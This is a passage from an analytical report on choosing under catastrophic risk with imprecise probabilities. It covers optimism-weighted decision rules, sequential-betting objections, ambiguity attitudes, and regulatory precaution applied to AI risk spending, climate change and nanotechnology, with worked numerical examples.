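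Growth can also create danger through the experiments it requires. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), running the same experiments sooner doesn't change their total risk, but faster growth increases it if the danger per year rises more than proportionally with the pace of experimentation. Suppose that at normal speed existing technology contributes 10 percentage points of risk and new experiments contribute 2.5. Doubling the speed halves the risk from existing technology to 5 points. If the annual danger of experiments rises with the square of their pace, it also doubles the risk from experiments to 5 points, so the total falls from 12.5 to 10. Doubling the speed again brings the total back to 12.5. In this example, the safest speed is faster than normal but still limited, and stopping altogether would leave the existing danger in place indefinitely.

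In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an early version, one commenter objected that fear of rivals can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich people become. This counts against the idea that wealth brings safety. It has less force against the other reason for speed, that society passes through each dangerous level of technology sooner, although that reason fails if technology ends up at a level that stays dangerous forever. The 2024 argument also concerns growth across all sectors, so it does not support accelerating one dangerous technology while the means of controlling it advance at their old pace.

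### Paying to reduce the risk

A society can also spend money to lower *p*. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes AI's arrival as given and asks what share of national income is worth spending to reduce the risk. He assumes that the risk of extinction is 1 per cent over ten years, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending equal to one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He values a life at $10 million and ignores future generations.

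The best policy in Jones's March 2025 draft is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 per cent of GDP but is zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, though he sees little reason to think this amount was optimal.

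Judging by the draft's own figures, 15.8 per cent seems too high. Spending that share of GDP every year for ten years adds up to almost 1.6 years' GDP. Jones values the lives at stake at about 120 years' GDP per person once the decade is over, so reducing the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only 0.4 years' GDP. The model appears to count one year of spending instead of ten. With all ten years counted, the best amount in his main case would be zero, and spending would become worthwhile only at a risk of about 2.4 per cent. At a risk of 5 per cent, it would be worth spending about 8 per cent of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates were 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, so his case for large spending may still hold for people who accept those estimates.

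*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that the risk of extinction makes people more impatient, because they are less likely to be around to enjoy the future. This gives them less reason to invest in preventing extinction, which may help explain why humanity spends so little on prevention.

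## When the probability of harm is known only within a range

The break-even risk is useful only if the chooser can tell whether the actual risk is above or below it. Suppose the earlier project, worth 100 if it succeeds and −400 if it fails, is the launch of a new technology, and waiting is again worth 0. The engineers agree only that the probability of harm is between 5 and 50 per cent. The break-even risk of 20 per cent lies inside that range, so the chooser needs a rule that can deal with the whole range.

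### Upper and lower expectations

If *p* is the probability of harm, launching has an expected utility of 100(1 − *p*) − 400*p*, or 100 − 500*p*. This is 75 when *p* is 0.05 and −150 when *p* is 0.5. An option's upper and lower expectations are its highest and lowest expected utilities across the admissible probabilities, here 75 and −150.

Under gamma-maximax the chooser takes the option with the highest upper expectation. She launches, because 75 is more than 0. Under gamma-maximin she compares lower expectations and waits, because −150 is less than 0. The weighted rule between them, which economists call alpha-maxmin, scores each option by

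*w* × (upper expectation) + (1 − *w*) × (lower expectation).

Launching then scores 225*w* − 150, so she launches only if her optimism weight is above 2/3. (The alpha in the name is usually the weight on the lower expectation.)

Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, describes rules of this kind as combining expected utility with the rules for decisions under ignorance. All three rules agree with expected utility when only one probability is admissible, and become maximax, maximin and the Hurwicz criterion when every probability is admissible.

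Gamma-maximax corrects two of maximax's faults. First, it takes account of what the chooser knows about the probabilities. If the probability of harm were between 30 and 90 per cent, launching would have an upper expectation of −50, and the rule would favour waiting. Second, it respects strict dominance as long as every state has some minimum probability. Maximax gives the same rank to a medicine that cures two of three possible diseases and one that cures only one of those two. If each disease has a probability of at least 5 per cent, the medicines' upper expectations are 9.5 and 9, so gamma-maximax selects the better one.

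A probability may be known only within a range even when experts agree. In *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities*, Pittarelli (2013) imagines a container in which 70 per cent of the objects are black and the rest white, while 60 per cent are spheres and the rest cylinders. Nobody knows how colour and shape are related, so white spheres could make up anything from 0 to 30 per cent of the objects. A bet on drawing a white sphere wins 540 or loses 50, and its expected utility lies between −50 and 127. A bet on a black cylinder wins 10 or loses 1, and its expected utility lies between 0.1 and 3.4. Gamma-maximin selects the black cylinder and gamma-maximax the white sphere. Someone who assumed that colour and shape were independent would also bet on the white sphere, because they would put its probability at 18 per cent.

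Pittarelli thinks gamma-maximin can be too pessimistic. In another of his examples, one option has an expected utility between 4.8 and 6, and the other between 4.7 and 950. Gamma-maximin selects the first because its lower bound is 0.1 higher, but any optimism weight above about 0.0001 would favor the second. This is a good argument for giving the upper expectation some weight, but choosing the launch requires a weight of two-thirds.

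### What a wider range does to the choice

Suppose new doubts raise the highest admissible probability of harm from 50 to 90 per cent. The lower expectation of launching falls to −350, but the upper expectation is still 75, so gamma-maximax's recommendation does not change. The weighted rule now favours launching only if the weight on the upper expectation is above 0.82.

Now suppose the highest probability stays at 50 per cent, but the engineers can say only that the risk is at least 1 per cent, rather than at least 5. Launching then looks better under an optimistic rule, even though the engineers know less than before.

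| Probability of harm | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Optimism weight needed to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–50% | −150 | 75 | above 0.67 |
| 5–90% | −350 | 75 | above 0.82 |
| 1–50% | −150 | 95 | above 0.61 |
| 30–90% | −350 | −50 | no weight is enough |

Someone with a weight of 0.65 waits if she knows that the risk is at least 5 per cent, but launches if she loses that information. Gamma-maximin has the opposite flaw. Under this rule, launching scores −150 whether the range is 1 to 50 per cent or 49 to 50 per cent, so the score doesn't reflect the chance that the technology is safe.

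This matters in practice because someone has to decide where the range ends. If it covers every credible expert's estimate, a single new estimate of 1 per cent can make launching more attractive to an optimist, however many other experts disagree. A single alarming estimate can likewise make a pessimist less willing to launch. The chooser could give less weight to outlying estimates, but if she does this consistently she ends up with an average, which is a single probability.

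Another remedy is to become more cautious as the ambiguity grows. Denœux reviews a proposal by Ma and colleagues that sets the weight on the lower expectation equal to a measure of ambiguity. With only two outcomes, this measure is the width of the range. For a range of 5 to 50 per cent, the optimism weight is then 0.55 and launching scores −26.3. For a range of 1 to 50 per cent, the weight drops to 0.51 but the score still rises slightly, to −25.1, so the proposal doesn't remove the oddity in this case. Denœux also finds it weakly justified.

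### Rules that leave the choice open

Some theorists think that a chooser with a range of probabilities should not expect a single answer. Under E-admissibility, she keeps every option that has the highest expected utility for at least one admissible probability. Under maximality, she drops an option only if another option has a higher expected utility for every admissible probability. Interval dominance is weaker still, and drops an option only if its highest expected utility across the range is below another option's lowest. In the launch example, all three rules keep both options, because launching is better when the probability of harm is below 20 per cent and waiting is better when it is above.

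*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares the rules using six bets on a coin whose probability of landing heads is between 28 and 70 per cent.

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
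| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

Gamma-maximax selects bet 2 and gamma-maximin selects bet 5. Interval dominance eliminates only bet 4, whose expected value is always below the 2.35 that bet 5 guarantees. Maximality also eliminates bet 6, because bet 1 is better whenever the probability of heads is below 75 per cent. E-admissibility eliminates bet 5 as well, because either bet 2 or bet 3 is always better. Bet 2 is better than bet 5 if the probability of heads is below about 41 per cent, and bet 3 is better if it is above 35 per cent.

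Gamma-maximin has therefore selected a bet that isn't the best under any admissible probability. Gamma-maximax cannot do this. At the probability where its selected option reaches its upper expectation, no other option does better, because no other option exceeds that expectation at any admissible probability. Someone who accepted that one probability could therefore make the same choice as the optimist.

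How much this counts in her favour depends on what one thinks of guarantees. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin criticised E-admissibility with a case that Pittarelli repeats. A coin lands heads with a probability between 40 and 60 per cent, two risky bets each have a lower expectation of −197, and a third option pays 0 for certain. At every probability in that range, at least one of the bets has an expectation above 0, so E-admissibility excludes the safe option. But which bet that is depends on the probability, and many people would want the safe option because they don't know which bet is the good one. The disagreement is about the value of hedging, as it was with Milnor's convexity condition.

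Troffaes points out an advantage of the permissive rules. As the range of probabilities narrows, the set of acceptable options can only shrink, whereas gamma-maximax and gamma-maximin usually select one option even when the chooser knows nothing about the probabilities. The permissive rules show how far the evidence narrows the choice, but the chooser still has to act. In Pittarelli's slightly simplified account, the philosopher Isaac Levi, who developed E-admissibility, would have her apply maximin to the remaining options. In the launch example she would wait, even if the range were 1 to 21 per cent.

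### When waiting is dangerous too

Suppose now that waiting leads to the same loss of 400 with a probability *q* between 20 and 40 per cent, and that launching would remove this danger. The expected utility of waiting, −400*q*, lies between −160 and −80.

| Option | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | −150 | 75 |
| Wait | −160 | −80 |

The optimist launches because 75 is more than −80, and the pessimist launches because −150 is more than −160. The pessimist's margin is small, and she would wait if the probability of harm from launching could exceed 52 per cent. But with the figures in the table, launching is better on both measures, so the rule chooses it at every optimism weight.

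Yet waiting may be the better choice. If the probability of harm is 50 per cent for launching and only 20 per cent for waiting, launching is worth −150 and waiting −80. Neither rule uses this combination, because gamma-maximax compares the options at their lowest probabilities of harm and gamma-maximin at their highest. If the two probabilities can vary independently, both options are E-admissible.

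Whether the two risks vary independently depends on why waiting is dangerous. The danger may be that a rival will launch the same technology, in which case both risks depend on how hard it is to control. If it is easy to control, the risks are 5 per cent for launching and 20 per cent for waiting. If it is hard, they are 50 and 40 per cent, and between these extremes they rise in step. Launching is then better throughout, by 155 units at the easy end and by 10 at the hard end, so it is the only E-admissible option. If waiting is dangerous because of an unrelated plague, the risks vary independently, and the agreement between optimist and pessimist is much weaker evidence for launching.

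The same thing happens in an investment problem that Denœux works through. One of four investments has both the highest lower expectation, 30.2, and the highest upper expectation, 54.8, so it ranks first for every optimism weight. A steadier investment, with lower and upper expectations of 29 and 35.6, is still E-admissible. If the first economic scenario has a probability of 0.6 and the third 0.4, which the evidence allows, the steadier investment has an expectation of 31.4 and the other 30.2.

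### Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst

The weighted rule has an axiomatic foundation much like that of the Hurwicz criterion. Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci studied a broad class of rankings that satisfy continuity, dominance and certainty independence. Certainty independence means that the ranking of two options stays the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same guaranteed outcome. For example, if launching is better than a small trial, then a coin toss between launching and a sure 20 must be better than a coin toss between the trial and a sure 20. Expected utility, gamma-maximin and the weighted rule all belong to this class.

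Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, single out the weighted rule by starting with a cautious person who calls one option at least as good as another only if both its lower and its upper expectation are at least as high. She cannot rank launching against a safe 0, because launching has the better upper expectation but the worse lower one. When waiting is dangerous too, she can rank the options and prefers to launch.

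She reaches this choice through their most distinctive axiom, which compares each option with guaranteed payoffs. She prefers a sure 0 to waiting but cannot rank it against launching. She prefers launching to a sure −155 but cannot rank waiting against that payoff. Because both comparisons favour launching, the axiom requires her to choose it.

Bardier and colleagues then ask how such a person could choose if she had to rank every pair of options. They prove that if her complete ranking is consistent with the judgements she has already made and belongs to Ghirardato and colleagues' class, it must follow the weighted rule, with the same weight for every option. The reasoning resembles Maskin's derivation of the Hurwicz criterion, with certainty independence in place of linearity.

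The theorem therefore has the same weaknesses: it supports no particular weight and rules out greater caution at higher stakes. The axiom about guaranteed payoffs is also disputable. It requires launching in a case where waiting would be better if launching turned out to be dangerous and waiting fairly safe. Bardier and colleagues defend it by arguing that stricter standards leave too many options unranked. One such standard, due to Truman Bewley, requires every admissible probability to favour the same option. Another requires one option's lower expectation to exceed the other's upper expectation. Neither would rank launching against dangerous waiting. Being able to decide is useful, but someone who thinks the evidence doesn't settle which option is better will see no reason to accept an axiom just because it ranks them.

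In the general version of the model, a person can use different sets of probabilities for her hopes and her fears. For example, a basketball fan can bet $30 on her team to win $50, or $30 against it to win $34. Experts put her team's chance of winning between one-third and one-half. The expected result ranges from a $3.33 loss to a $10 gain if she bets on her team, and from a $2 gain to a $12.67 gain if she bets against it, so betting against it is better in both the worst case and the best case. If she adds 2 percentage points to her team's chances when she imagines the best case for either bet, the best expected gain becomes $11.60 for betting on her team and $11.39 for betting against it, and she no longer prefers to bet against it. This may describe fans well, but it is poor advice, because part of her optimism is now a belief about the team, and the experts' evidence counts against that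 belief.

### How wrong would the estimate have to be?

All these rules need to know where the range ends. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed a method for people who have a best estimate but no idea how far wrong it could be. Ben-Haim (2000), in *Robust Rationality and Decisions Under Severe Uncertainty*, lets the range grow outwards from the estimate and defines two quantities:

- *Robustness* is the largest error in the estimate at which an option is still certain to deliver a minimum acceptable reward.
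- *Opportuneness*, which he calls the opportunity function, is the smallest error at which the option could deliver a much larger reward that the chooser hopes for.

High robustness is good. For opportuneness a low number is good, because it means that a small pleasant surprise would be enough.

To apply this to the launch, suppose the best estimate of the probability of harm is 15 per cent. The alternative is a limited launch that gains 40 or loses 100. The chooser will not accept an expected utility below 0, and she hopes for 35.

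| Option | Expected utility at the estimate | Robustness | Opportuneness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full launch | 25 | 5 points | 2 points |
| Limited launch | 19 | 13.6 points | 11.4 points |

The full launch becomes unacceptable if the true risk is more than 5 percentage points above the estimate, but it reaches the hoped-for 35 if the risk is 2 points below. The limited launch remains acceptable with a larger underestimate of the risk, but the true risk would have to be much further below the estimate for it to reach 35. Ben-Haim shows that this kind of conflict is common but not inevitable. If better safeguards cut the loss from a failed full launch from 400 to 200, the full launch would beat both original options on both measures.

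He also proves that robustness always falls as the chooser demands more. In his example of a manufacturer with uncertain costs, cutting the required profit from 1 to 0.1 quadruples robustness, while raising it from 1 to 2 reduces robustness by only a sixth. He remarks that someone who has already accepted such low robustness might as well aim for a very large profit. This argument for boldness is limited because it applies only when the chooser has already given up most of the robustness and would lose little more by demanding a higher profit.

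Opportuneness is more informative for optimists than a best case, because it measures how much has to go right. But it does not determine how to weigh a good surprise against a bad one. The results also depend heavily on the best estimate. If it were 25 per cent instead of 15, the full launch would have an expected utility of −25 and no robustness. A chooser who is severely uncertain about the risk may have little reason to trust any estimate.

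### Bets that come one after another

A rule that seems reasonable for a single choice may do badly over a series of choices. Elga (2010) uses this in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* to argue that a perfectly rational person would never have a range of probabilities for an event.

In his example, someone thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is between 10 and 80 per cent. She knows she will be offered two bets in quick succession and learn nothing about the weather in between. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both can't be rational. But the lower expectations are −$5 for A and −$7.50 for B, so she refuses both if she applies gamma-maximin to each bet separately. E-admissibility also permits her to refuse both, because each refusal is best for some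 admissible probability.

An optimist passes this test but fails the reverse one, accepting two bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose Bet C wins $10 if it rains and loses $15 otherwise, while Bet D wins $10 if it stays dry and loses $15 otherwise. Their upper expectations are $5 and $7.50. If she applies gamma-maximax to one bet at a time, she accepts both and is certain to lose $5. The same happens with any optimism weight above 5/7. At a weight of 0.8, she acts as if the chance of rain were 66 per cent when she considers Bet C and 24 per cent when she considers Bet D. Denœux mentions Thomas Strat's proposal to interpret the weight on the lower expectation as a subjective probability that the ambiguity will resolve unfavourably. These bets are a problem for that interpretation, as option A and its mirror image were for the Hurwicz weight.

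In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded that his argument does not work against gamma-maximin, a pessimistic rule, if the chooser anticipates her own behaviour. She sees that if she accepts Bet A, she will also accept Bet B, because it turns a risky position into a sure $5. If she refuses Bet A, she will also refuse Bet B and end with nothing. So she accepts both.

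The optimist can avoid a certain loss in the same way. If she holds Bet C, adding Bet D would replace an upper expectation of $5 with a certain loss of $5, so she would refuse Bet D. If she declines Bet C, she will accept Bet D alone, with an upper expectation of $7.50. Because $7.50 is more than $5, she declines Bet C and accepts Bet D.

But looking ahead creates a new difficulty with free information. Elga notes that gamma-maximin sometimes requires people to pay to avoid learning something relevant, a result he credits to Teddy Seidenfeld. For example, a bet on a fair coin might win $15 on heads and lose $10 on tails, so it is worth $2.50 on average. Before betting, the chooser can learn whether the coin matches yesterday's weather in a distant town, with heads matching rain and tails matching dry weather. She knows only that the probability of rain there was between 10 and 90 per cent,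 and that the weather had nothing to do with the coin.

If she hears that they match, the probability of heads becomes the probability that it rained, which is anywhere between 10 and 90 per cent. If she hears that they don't, the range is the same. Either way the lower expectation of the bet falls to −$7.50, so under gamma-maximin she refuses it. Since she can foresee this, she would pay up to $2.50 not to hear the message.

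Optimists have the same problem. Suppose the bet wins $10 on heads and loses $15 on tails, so its expected value is −$2.50 and the chooser plans to decline. After either message, its upper expectation is $7.50, and under gamma-maximax she accepts. She knows beforehand that either message will make her abandon a sensible plan, so she too would pay up to $2.50 to avoid hearing it. An optimism weight between 0.375 and 0.625 avoids the problem in both of these bets, which modestly favours moderate weights.

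The permissive rules face a different problem. Suppose preparing for the launch costs 10, which cannot be recovered. Under E-admissibility the chooser may prepare, because the launch would still be worth 65 if the risk were 5 per cent. Once she has prepared, she may decide to wait, because waiting is best if the risk is 50 per cent. She is then 10 units worse off than if she had done nothing, although she has learned nothing new.

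She could avoid this by making a plan and keeping to it. Elga objects that if she cares only about the payoffs and doesn't mind breaking plans, having made one gives her no reason to follow it. He also rejects the idea that her range should narrow to fit what she has done. Someone unsure about the weather who happened to put on a raincoat would then have to become confident of rain. Finally, he rejects a rule that allows each choice but forbids the series, since the final choice has the same consequences whatever came before it.

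A fixed weight would prevent some of these failures, but Elga thinks it defeats the purpose of having a range. With a weight of one-half and a range of 10 to 80 per cent, a ticket that pays $100 if it rains is worth exactly $45. Evidence too vague to justify a probability of exactly 45 per cent also seems too vague to justify a price of exactly $45. He later added that Sarah Moss had found a case in which someone who follows this midpoint rule bets in a way that no single set of precise probabilities could explain.

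Defenders of ranges have answered in several ways. Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both A and B, because she may use different probabilities in each decision. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable series of decisions. *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (Sud, 2013) offers a rule that solves Elga's puzzle, but then constructs a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to avoid.

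Elga's argument is strongest against people who treat every decision in isolation. It is less convincing as proof that the engineers should settle on a single figure for the risk. He admits that he has no further argument against someone who finds it acceptable to refuse both bets, and a made-up probability of 17 per cent would protect the engineers from inconsistency without making the launch safer. The practical lesson for optimists is to evaluate the whole programme of preparation, testing and launch at once, because someone who approves each stage for its own best case can end up with a programme that loses money in every case.

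### When people seek ambiguity

Psychologists and economists have studied how people choose when the odds are unclear. In the usual experiment, which goes back to Daniel Ellsberg, people can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, or from an urn with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many prefer the known urn whichever colour they bet on. Because of this preference, called ambiguity aversion, pessimistic rules long seemed the natural description of human behaviour.

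The wider evidence is more mixed. Bardier and colleagues cite Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen's 2015 survey of experiments, which reports that the same people may avoid ambiguity in some problems and seek it in others. Student participants in the experiments also gave extreme outcomes too much weight and responded too little to changes in likelihood between the extremes. Later studies found the same insensitivity in the general population.

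A single optimism weight can produce both attitudes. Suppose the urns contain either two or ten colours, with equal numbers of each colour in the known urn and any proportions at all in the unknown one. Someone with an optimism weight of 0.4 would value bets of 100 units as follows:

| Bet | Known urn | Unknown urn | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win if one of two colours appears | 50 | 40 | Known |
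| Win if one of ten colours appears | 10 | 40 | Unknown |
| Lose if one of ten colours appears | −10 | −60 | Known |
| Lose unless one of ten colours appears | −90 | −60 | Unknown |

She avoids ambiguity when a gain is fairly likely or a loss is unlikely, but seeks it when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, because the unknown urn might be full of the colour she needs. Her optimism weight is below one-half throughout, so she is more pessimistic than optimistic.

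The rule exaggerates the effect. It values a bet on the unknown urn at 40 whether there are two colours or ten, though few people would value the two bets equally. A narrower range of probabilities reduces the exaggeration. If she thinks the share of any one of the ten colours is at most 30 per cent, she values the second bet on the unknown urn at 12, still slightly above the 10 for the known urn. Bardier and colleagues report that the version with separate sets for hopes and fears can combine ambiguity aversion for likely and moderately likely events with ambiguity seeking for unlikely ones.

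If people behave this way, unclear risks from a dangerous technology will put off those who think disaster is unlikely without it, but attract those who think disaster is likely anyway, because the technology might turn out to be safer than expected. This attraction can be sound when the unclear option offers a better chance of survival. In the last row of the table, however, the person has no evidence that the unknown urn contains more of the colour she needs, and she would find it just as attractive if she needed any other colour.

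## What regulators should do when harms and benefits both have unknown odds

A regulator who permits or bans a new technology decides for millions of people, often without knowing how likely its worst harms or greatest benefits are. Some lawyers and philosophers think that regulators in this position should follow maximin and rule out the worst case. Others reply that doing so can mean giving up far too much.

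### When to remove the worst case

In *Maximin* (2020), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the maximin rule is generally bad for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he allows some exceptions. Removing the worst case may make sense if it is very bad and fairly likely, or if it is unlikely but so bad that removing it is still worth the expense. It may also make sense if the probabilities have a "fat tail", meaning extreme outcomes are more likely than on a bell curve, or if nobody can assign probabilities at all.

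Only the last exception gives maximin much independent support. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 1,000. Expected utility recommends it whenever the probability of the loss is above 0.1 per cent, whereas maximin recommends it however small the probability. A fat tail changes the expected loss but doesn't require a new rule. In practice, though, the two cases overlap. As Farber (2012) points out in *Uncertainty*, records rarely include events from the tail, so nobody can tell how fat it is.

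Sunstein returned to the case without probabilities in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. (The economist Frank Knight used "uncertainty" for what this report calls ignorance.) He finds maximin tempting there, but sees serious problems with it if removing the worst case imposes high costs, gives up very large benefits or creates new risks of unknown probability.

High costs matter because a society that spends all it can afford on removing one catastrophe of unknown probability may have nothing left to prevent a lesser harm that is 90 per cent likely. When a precaution carries its own risks, maximin may also fail to favour any option. A government might ban geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, because it could ruin the world's harvests, but the ban would leave the danger of extreme warming in place. If the two disasters are equally bad, maximin ranks banning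 and allowing geoengineering equally.

Sunstein would have the regulator ask how much worse one worst case is than the other, and how much she would lose by avoiding the worse one. She needs to know roughly how good or bad the outcomes are, but not how likely they are. In one example, a technology would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Under maximin she would ban it, but Sunstein thinks a regulator might reasonably allow it if the loss is not serious. If she values the outcomes in dollars, any optimism weight above 0.005 would lead her to allow it.

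Sunstein even recommends maximax when the options have similar worst cases and one has a far better best case. This goes wrong if the more attractive option is also much more likely to end in disaster, as in the earlier choice between developing a technology fast and abstaining. When a real catastrophe has unknown odds and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, even if some later prove unnecessary.

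### Miracles as the mirror image of catastrophes

Sunstein uses "miracles" to mean extremely large benefits of low or unknown probability, and *Maximin* suggests that they may mirror worst cases. Rowell develops the comparison in *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios* (2020), pointing out that preventing a pandemic that would kill five million people saves as many lives as curing a disease that would kill five million. She argues that if the size or uncertainty of a catastrophe justifies special precautions, the same features should justify special efforts to bring about a miracle, unless someone can point to a relevant difference.

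She therefore imagines a "proactive principle" to match the precautionary one. Under it, policymakers would promote the best case whenever a wonderful outcome is possible, but she found no example of its use in policy. She accepts that the two principles can conflict over technologies such as genetic modification. In their strictest forms, the proactive principle is maximax and the precautionary principle is maximin, so a regulator who accepts both still needs a way to weigh one against the other.

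Rowell also looks for differences that might justify treating catastrophes and miracles unequally. People tend to care more about losses than about gains of the same size, but she considers it a hard question whether policy should do the same. Catastrophes also make people poorer, while miracles make them richer, and losing half one's income usually hurts more than gaining the same sum helps. This is a good reason to measure outcomes in utility instead of money, but a regulator who already does so has no further reason here to favour caution.

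The option to wait for more evidence can change a regulator's decision. Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 100 if it is safe and causes an irreversible loss of 400 if it isn't. If a regulator using the Hurwicz criterion must either approve it or ban it permanently, she should approve it if her optimism weight is above 0.8. Now suppose she can wait five years for tests that will settle whether it is safe, but the delay would reduce the benefit from 100 to 90. Waiting is worth 90 if the technology is safe and 0 if it isn't, because she would then ban it. She should therefore approve it at once only if her weight is above 400/410, or about 0.98. Under maximax, she should still approve it at once, because 100 is more than 90.

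This advantage depends on how much benefit is lost during the delay and what regulators learn from the tests. If the technology is a cure, patients who die during the five years never benefit from it. If the delay reduced the benefit to 20, the weight needed for immediate approval would fall to 0.83, close to its original value. If the tests revealed nothing, waiting would only postpone the same choice. Some breakthroughs, such as a vaccine during a pandemic, are valuable because they prevent a catastrophe, so delaying them can cause irreversible harm. The symmetry therefore largely holds unless the benefit would still be available after the delay.

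### Farber's weighted precaution

Daniel Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, proposes to weigh the two sides explicitly. Under his "α-precautionary principle", which adapts the weighted rule for ambiguity, officials score a policy by a weighted average of its best and worst plausible cases. His α is the weight on the worst case. In terms of the optimism weight *w*, the cost of doing nothing about a danger is

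(1 − *w*) × (harm in the worst case) + *w* × (harm in the best case).

Farber applies this to climate change. If unchecked warming would do $1 trillion of harm at worst and none at best, a government that gives each case a weight of 0.5 should be willing to pay up to $500 billion to avoid it.

He then makes the worst case far worse and the government far more optimistic. At worst, warming destroys civilisation, which he values at $1,000 trillion. At best, it benefits the world by $1 trillion. With an optimism weight of 0.99, doing nothing costs

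0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 1 = 9.01,

or about $9 trillion. Farber concludes that even a highly optimistic government should invest seriously in limiting climate change.

His figure for the loss of civilisation contains a slip. It comes from an estimate that the world's present and future consumption is worth about $10¹⁶, which is $10,000 trillion. Here is the cost of doing nothing with each figure:

| Optimism weight | Worst case of $1,000 trillion | Worst case of $10,000 trillion |
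|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $499.5 trillion | $4,999.5 trillion |
| 0.9 | $99.1 trillion | $999.1 trillion |
| 0.99 | $9 trillion | $99 trillion |
| 0.999 | $1 billion | $9 trillion |
| 0.9999 | none (a net benefit) | $100 million |

Almost any weight justifies some spending, but the amount varies widely. With Farber's worst case, a weight of 0.9 would justify spending more than a year and a half of world output at its 2008 level, while 0.99 would justify about two months' output and 0.999 almost nothing. These sums are upper limits because they assume the spending removes the danger completely. A policy that only halved the worst-case loss and also gave up the possible benefit of warming would be worth about $4 trillion at a weight of 0.99, instead of $9 trillion.

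Farber thinks the exact amount hardly matters, because it is probably more than any political system would agree to spend. He therefore recommends the strictest climate policy that is politically feasible. That conclusion depends mainly on his choice of worst case. If warming could cost at most $1 trillion and could also bring a benefit of $1 trillion, the government should pay to prevent it only if its optimism weight were below 0.5.

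The weights can also be read as probabilities. Farber cites an estimate by the economist Martin Weitzman that warming has about a 1 per cent chance of reaching 20°C. A government would get the same $9 trillion from an ordinary expected-value calculation if it accepted this estimate, expected such warming to end civilisation and otherwise expected the $1 trillion benefit. Read this way, a weight of 0.99 isn't especially optimistic, and a weight of 0.5 gives the end of civilisation a 50 per cent chance.

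Farber reaches a milder conclusion about nanotechnology, which uses particles so small that familiar substances can behave in new ways. Some nanomaterials have damaged the lungs of mice, but the technology might lead to new cancer treatments, clean water and much better renewable energy. Farber gives no figures, but if the best and worst cases were equally large, an optimism weight above 0.5 would be enough to justify going ahead. His second climate example requires a weight above 0.999 to justify doing nothing. He would let nanotechnology research continue, fund safety studies and restrict uses that might expose the public until more is known.

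The catastrophe-risk specialist Gordon Woo, in *Comment on "Uncertainty"*, sees a practical advantage in this method's explicit calculation, which lets others check officials' reasoning. Officials who invoke precaution may already be weighing the lost benefits without saying so.

### Who may choose the weight for other people

In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022), Farber reduces his method to three questions: what is the best case plausible enough to consider, what is the worst, and how optimistic should the government be in balancing them? He wants elected or appointed officials to answer them, because experts' technical analysis can hide value judgements. Legislators, journalists and outside experts could then challenge the answers. In his earlier article, he suggested that the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees American regulation, could set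 a benchmark weight and review agencies that depart from it.

This is a reasonable account of who should decide, but it gives officials little help in choosing a number. Farber suggests they might learn from how people handle ambiguity in their own lives. But the same people avoid ambiguity in some choices and seek it in others, so their behaviour doesn't reveal a single weight for officials to copy. People also differ. Suppose approving a technology requires a weight above 0.8, and three citizens have weights of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.1. Two of the three would approve it, but their average weight is about 0.62, which is too low for approval.

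A benchmark would stop agencies from choosing whatever weight suits the decision they already prefer. However, a food additive and a danger that could end civilisation should not get the same weight. Farber's oversight agency could allow different weights, but it would have to justify them.

Elections are a weaker check on officials than usual when the harm is irreversible, because voters can remove an official who chose badly but cannot undo the damage. Future generations, who may bear most of the harm, also cannot vote. An official who gambles on other people's behalf should at least be able to give those who would lose a justification that doesn't rest on her own optimistic temperament.

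Some methods avoid the weight. Farber describes one from researchers at RAND, an American policy institute. They run computer models of a policy under hundreds or thousands of assumptions, find where it fails, and redesign it until it performs acceptably across a wide range of conditions. Officials still have to decide which failures are tolerable, but discussing particular failures is easier than defending an abstract number.

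### When caution costs little that matters

Defenders of precaution can accept many of these objections, because few of them would apply maximin to every choice. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, argued in 2006 that the rule is reasonable under four conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists them:

- Nobody can know the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
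- The decision-makers care relatively little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

The guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable in itself.

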